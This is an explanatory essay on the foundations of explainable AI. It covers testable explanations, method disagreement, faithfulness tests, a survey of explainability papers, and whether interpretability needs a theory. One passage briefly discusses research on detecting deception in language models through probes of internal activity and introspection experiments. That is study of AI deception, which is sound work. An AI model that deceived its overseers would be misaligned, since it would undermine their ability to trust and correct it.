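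Knowing what a model uses may suggest a hypothesis about the world, and it is easy to invent one that fits. Boge and Mosig compare the danger to "just-so stories" in evolutionary biology, in which someone can always think of a purpose for a trait. They adopt the philosopher Heather Douglas's requirement that a scientific explanation must make testable predictions available. To say what a good test is, they use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E, given what is already known:

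[P(H given E) − P(H given not-E)] ÷ [P(H given E) + P(H given not-E)].

The power of a hypothesis H to explain evidence E runs from −1, when H would perfectly explain the absence of E, to 1, when H perfectly explains E. A good way to test two rival hypotheses is to look for evidence that only one of them explains.

They apply this to a study by Schuhmacher and colleagues, who trained a network to recognise tumours in images of tissue. An activation map highlighted certain regions of each image. The obvious hypothesis was that these regions contained cancer, but the network might have been responding only to bright pixels. Looking at the image again couldn't show which was true. The researchers therefore stained the tissue, a standard way to make tumours visible, and the stained tumours were consistent with the highlighted regions.

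Suppose the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, and the chance of such a match was 95% if the network was detecting cancer and 10% if it was detecting brightness. The match raises the probability of the cancer hypothesis from 50% to about 90%. Without a match, it would have fallen to about 5%. The measure for the cancer hypothesis is therefore (0.905 − 0.053) ÷ (0.905 + 0.053), or about 0.89. The measure for the brightness hypothesis is about −0.82.

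Boge and Mosig recognise that this test supports a claim about the network rather than the disease, since doctors already knew what tumours were. A second study came closer to explaining the disease. A network identified tumours with a particular defect in DNA repair, and its heatmaps highlighted regions containing mucus, which biologists had already linked to the defect. But the explanation came almost entirely from existing theory. The heatmaps agreed with that theory and provided no new prediction that could have counted against it.

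Their third case is from pharmacology, where researchers wanted to know why some compounds act on two targets in the body instead of one. They trained models to recognise such compounds for one pair of targets, but the models typically did no better than guessing on other pairs. This counts against the idea that all such compounds share a general structural feature. The researchers then used Shapley values to look for groups of atoms that mattered for particular pairs. Boge and Mosig regard this as the best of the three cases because its hypotheses are about the compounds themselves and further experiments could disprove them.

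This standard is right for scientific claims, and meeting it takes the kind of outside evidence that Oh and Jin require. But a test rules out only the rival explanations that predict a different result. The staining would have matched just as well if the tumour network had been responding to another tissue change that always accompanies cancer.

### What a passed test leaves open

An experiment can refute a claimed explanation even if the experimenters have no agreed definition of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues needed to assume only that an explanation of what a network has learned must depend on what it has learned, which any account of explanation would accept.

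Passing a test is less informative than failing one. A program could multiply all of a network's weights together in some complicated way and display the result as a pattern of coloured squares. The pattern would change completely if someone randomised the weights or retrained the network on shuffled labels, so the program would pass both of the 2018 tests more easily than Grad-CAM. The squares would obviously explain nothing, but the tests give no reason to reject them. Tests with people have a similar gap, since the clerk who predicts refusals from an applicant's part of town could score well on a test of prediction.

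## Why do experiments on explanations need a theory?

Anyone who rejects the coloured squares has some idea of what an explanation should provide that the squares don't. That idea can stay vague as long as a test only has to eliminate bad methods. It must be more definite when several methods pass the test but explain the same prediction differently, as often happens in data scientists' work.

### When methods disagree

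Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, were the first to study such conflicts in their own right. They interviewed 25 data scientists from three American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, and instead compared which inputs scored highest, in what order and with what sign. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy contributed to the decision according to one explanation and counted against it according to another.

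Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. One is feature agreement, the share of top inputs that two methods have in common. Another is rank agreement, which counts only the inputs that both methods put in the same position. Suppose the lender's formula scores an applicant with income 3 and debt 1. The gradients are 2 for income and −3 for debt, so debt ranks first. Another method, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the input's value, giving 6 and −3, so income ranks first. Feature agreement for the top two inputs is 1, but rank agreement is 0.

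The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that predicted COMPAS risk categories from seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, the results depended on whether the methods scored whole segments of a picture or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had one of 0.001.

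On the tabular data, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. For the loan formula, this pattern follows from the definitions. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies of the input, and the formula has the same slopes everywhere, so SmoothGrad also gives 2 and −3. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 6 and −3, the same as gradient × input. Gradients and SmoothGrad describe the effect of a small change, while the other two methods divide up the difference between the formula's output for this applicant and its output for one with no income and no debt.

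Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may increase with a model's complexity because the true explanation is harder to reach and the methods fail in different ways. That may be part of the reason, but not all of it, since two exact accounts of a three-parameter formula also conflict. A data scientist who assumes that every disagreement is an error will look for the one correct method. If they know which question each method answers, they can see that some disagreements need no resolution.

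Few practitioners seem to have such a principle. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to another 25 people from universities and companies, and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose a common version of SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. When asked how they resolved disagreements, 86% described ad hoc rules or were unsure.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju later looked for the source of the disagreements by treating the methods as different ways of approximating a model with a simpler function. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead made agreement a goal of training, so that developers could control how much the methods disagree about a model. It deliberately took no position on whether the methods explain anything. Without such a position, agreement is weak evidence that the methods explain the model, because two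 methods can agree on every photograph of a bird just by tracing the bird's outline.

### When tests disagree

Researchers cannot settle these conflicts just by testing each method for faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that the tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. Researchers may randomise a network's weights, change the inputs that an explanation ranks highly to see how the output responds, or delete those inputs from the data and train a new network.

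Suppose a lender's records give every income twice, in euros and in dollars, and a network trained on them uses only the euros. An attribution method correctly gives the dollars a score of zero. If a researcher scrambles the euro figures, the network's decisions change, so the attribution passes. If the researcher instead deletes the euro figures and retrains, the new network uses the dollars and is just as accurate, so the euros look unimportant and the attribution fails. The first test measures what this network relies on, while the second measures what any network would need from these data. A researcher who sets out to test "faithfulness" without defining it can't tell which result matters.

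Moshkovitz and colleagues think this ambiguity has prolonged the dispute over attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each of the other words when it processes a word. "Attention is not explanation" appeared in 2019, and a reply, "Attention is not not explanation", appeared the same year. Moshkovitz and colleagues see the same problem in research on written reasoning, where researchers use incompatible notions of faithfulness.

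### What 617 papers set out to do

In a paper presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, traces the paper to a 2023 workshop that he and some of his co-authors organised. They had asked for work on practical applications and were surprised by how little they received.

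To see whether this was typical, they searched the abstracts of conference papers for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, to pick out the papers that were mainly about explaining models and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. According to its answers, 77% of these papers proposed a new method and 11% claimed to have run a user study. 56% claimed to test faithfulness, about five times the 11% that formally defined what their explanations were for.

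Gemini recorded only what each paper claimed, not whether the claim was justified. The researchers agreed with 88% of 25 randomly chosen answers, but with so few answers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, and the sample averaged little more than one answer for each of the 20 questions. If Gemini were wrong 12% of the time on every question, it would answer yes for 12% of papers even when the right answer was always no. The two figures of 11% could therefore be well off. The share of papers with user studies was between 9% and 11% at every conference in the sample, but Gemini could also produce such stable figures by misreading papers in a consistent way.

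The sample also covers more kinds of research than the criticism does. Gemini classified half the papers as mainly about models that are explainable by design and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods that claim to help users, and largely exempt research that studies a network's internals for the sake of science. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

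### What practitioners reported

The researchers surveyed 43 practitioners and excluded nine who used only explainable-by-design models. Most of the remaining 34 were academics. Feature attribution was the most popular type of method, but its users named 16 different techniques. More than half of the 34 had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and only 29% because rigorous research supported it.

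To check their explanations, 44% compared them with expert knowledge and 12% ran a user study, while nearly a quarter did no check. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge is risky unless one has decided what the explanation is about. The COVID-19 network relied on X-ray markers, so a radiologist would think a faithful heatmap was wrong and an unfaithful one that highlighted the lungs was right. The comparison tests whether the network reasons as experts do only if the heatmap has already been shown to be faithful.

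Even so, about three-quarters of respondents said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part, and that earlier research found that data scientists were enthusiastic about tools they misunderstood. All nine respondents who used only explainable-by-design models also reported a moderate or significant benefit, but nine volunteers are too few for a comparison.

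### Four challenges and a checklist

Moshkovitz and colleagues group the problems into four challenges:

- **Definitions:** researchers need to state what they are explaining, to whom and for what purpose.
- **Properties:** they need to decide what a good explanation requires for that purpose. For example, a heatmap may correctly mark a lesion that a radiologist has already found but give no help with the diagnosis.
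- **Evaluations:** they need to show that a convenient measure, such as an explanation's stability, predicts how well people perform a particular task.
- **Applications:** they need to say who can act on an explanation and how. A developer can retrain a model, but a doctor usually can't.

Researchers can start with any of the four, but progress on one eventually requires progress on the others.

Under the checklist for future papers, a paper should define its goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that suits the goal, describe a real use, and evaluate the method with its intended users. Research on counterfactual explanations meets the first requirement because it has a definite objective, the smallest feasible change that would alter a decision, but the coloured squares would fail it. Srinivas admits that the team's own papers don't necessarily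 meet every requirement. He hopes that explainability will one day have an equivalent of ImageNet, an image-classification contest in which researchers agreed that a better score meant progress.

### Philosophy and a logic of inference

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability agree that they are looking for mechanisms but still have to decide what would show that they have found one. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that philosophers can help with three problems: how to divide a network into parts, what its features represent, and how to detect deception from its internal activity. Most of the team worked at a centre for the philosophy of AI in Copenhagen, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but they support it with good examples.

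Early studies of introspection asked language models about themselves and measured how accurate the answers were. But a model could answer accurately by inferring what systems like it tend to do, as an outsider might. The philosopher Robert Long proposed ways to rule this out, then worked with interpretability researchers on an experiment that compared how well a model predicted its own behaviour with how well a second model, trained on the first one's outputs, predicted it. If the first model predicts better, it seems to have access to itself that the second lacks. Philosophers have since distinguished between noticing an internal change and identifying it. When researchers at Anthropic altered a model's internal activity, the results showed that the model could notice a change, but did not show that it could identify what had changed.

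Lie detection is another example. Some researchers trained probes to read from a model's activity whether a statement was true, and took the probes' output to be what the model believed. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes generalised poorly and that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Later experimenters built new datasets and altered the model's activity to see whether its outputs changed as expected.

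Williams and colleagues accept that some interpretability researchers do this philosophy themselves, but argue that doing it well takes training and knowledge of the literature. Their examples support a narrower claim than the one in their title. Definitions of introspection and belief changed which controls the experimenters used, but neither case needed a general theory of explanation.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, come closer to using one. They propose five principles, mostly to stop researchers from mistaking one kind of finding for a stronger one:

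1. Treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis. A researcher who studies single neurons may miss a computation that depends on the joint activity of many.
2. Distinguish the information a network contains from the information it uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
4. Distinguish knowing what each part does from knowing how the parts depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes, then reconsider the choice of parts.

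They add that all such inferences depend on how researchers make their measurements.

The reasons for the third and fourth principles come partly from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden disturbance also upsets other regions, so the first experiment alone doesn't show what the silenced region does. Experiments that remove a component from a neural network are similarly hard to interpret, because later components can partly compensate for the loss.

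In mice, neurons on both sides of the brain are active while the animal prepares a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but it did not recover when they silenced both. Each side can therefore maintain the plan and restore the other, which researchers could not have learned by listing what each side does.

The first, third and fourth principles largely correspond to the new mechanists' requirements of parts, activities and organisation. Because Hu and colleagues begin with a definition of this kind, they can say what a successful probe or intervention contributes and which experiment should come next. However, they illustrate the principles with earlier studies and do not test them on a new network. They also set no limit on how complicated the mapping between a network and an algorithm can be.

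### Could the theory come later?

Deep learning is the obvious counterexample to the claim that experiments need a theoretical foundation. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory, but they acknowledge that researchers discovered today's training methods largely by trial and error and that theory still plays little role in everyday practice. They also note that engineers built steam engines before physicists developed thermodynamics. Explainability might also develop before it has a theory.

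Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in the accuracy of predictions on shared benchmarks. Steam engine makers could similarly measure how much work an engine did per tonne of coal. Researchers in explainability have no comparable measure, so trial and error may only give them more methods to choose from.

This is a strong reply, but it is a better argument for having a measure than for having a definition. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) describes how AI researchers never agreed on what intelligence is. Each research programme judged its own progress, and ideas of what counted as intelligence changed as systems mastered difficult tasks. Nguyen warns that such vagueness fragments evaluation and makes it harder to build on earlier work. Yet AI made great progress, because researchers could measure success at translation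 or chess without defining intelligence. They might likewise count the bugs developers find with an explanation without first settling what an explanation is.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider two other objections. The first is that existing methods may be so flawed that a theory built on them would be worthless. They reply that foundations include goals and tests for future methods as well as theorems about existing ones. The second is that quick, informal work helps people now. They agree and don't ask anyone to stop developing methods, but they predict that foundations will achieve more in the long run. They can't yet offer much evidence for that prediction.

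### Doing without a definition

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan makes the same complaint about vague terms but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property defines them correctly. But people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justified trust or avoiding discrimination, so Krishnan recommends pursuing those goals directly, with whatever tools work.

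*Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri's (2021) summary of Krishnan's paper, gives one reason for this advice. Tracing how a network reached an output may not justify the output, just as describing someone's neurons doesn't give their reasons for an answer. Pedeferri also quotes Krishnan's concession that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, examines proposed substitutes for explanations. Krishnan suggests that a model's reliability can justify trust in its outputs. Buijsman replies that a reliable model can still fail on an unusual patient. A program can flag such a patient, but it can't determine whether the model handled the case sensibly. When people and models disagree, Krishnan suggests finding out which indicators each uses. Buijsman objects that when a doctor and a model weigh the same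 indicators differently, someone has to decide whose weighing is better. He largely accepts that developers can address discrimination by examining outcomes and training data. He also admits that his replies don't show that explanations are necessary, since that depends on the stakes and on whether explanations help people spot mistakes.

*All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) proposes replacing transparency with justifiability, an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. One advantage is that justifiability is what many people who ask for explanations want. But researchers who test for it still need to define what counts as understanding why a decision is correct.

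Krishnan's direct approach also requires definitions. A developer who tests a model for discrimination must choose a measure, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a risk test will usually have at least one of the three faults they describe. No experiment can determine which fault is the most tolerable. Krishnan's argument therefore removes the need for a general definition of interpretability in many cases, but developers must still say what a particular test is for.

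### How much theory does an experiment need?

An experimenter needs a claim definite enough that some result would count against it, but making such a claim doesn't require a general theory. For example, anyone can test the claim "The lender would have approved an income of 1.3" by running the model once.

A theory becomes more important when researchers want to combine results, such as the conflicting scores from gradients and Integrated Gradients. It also helps them say what is missing from a method that has passed a test. An interventionist, for instance, would reject the coloured squares because nobody can use them to predict what would happen if an input changed.

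Experiments on explanations depend on theory more than theory depends on them, however. Philosophers developed and criticised their accounts using examples such as flagpoles and table salt, without running any experiments on explanations, but nobody can design such an experiment without some idea of what an explanation should do. Answering a question such as "Does this heatmap explain this diagnosis?" takes both theory and experiment, because it requires a standard and evidence that the heatmap meets it. The whole field doesn't have to adopt the same standard first. Two teams with different definitions can both produce lasting results, as long as each states its definition and tests what it claims.
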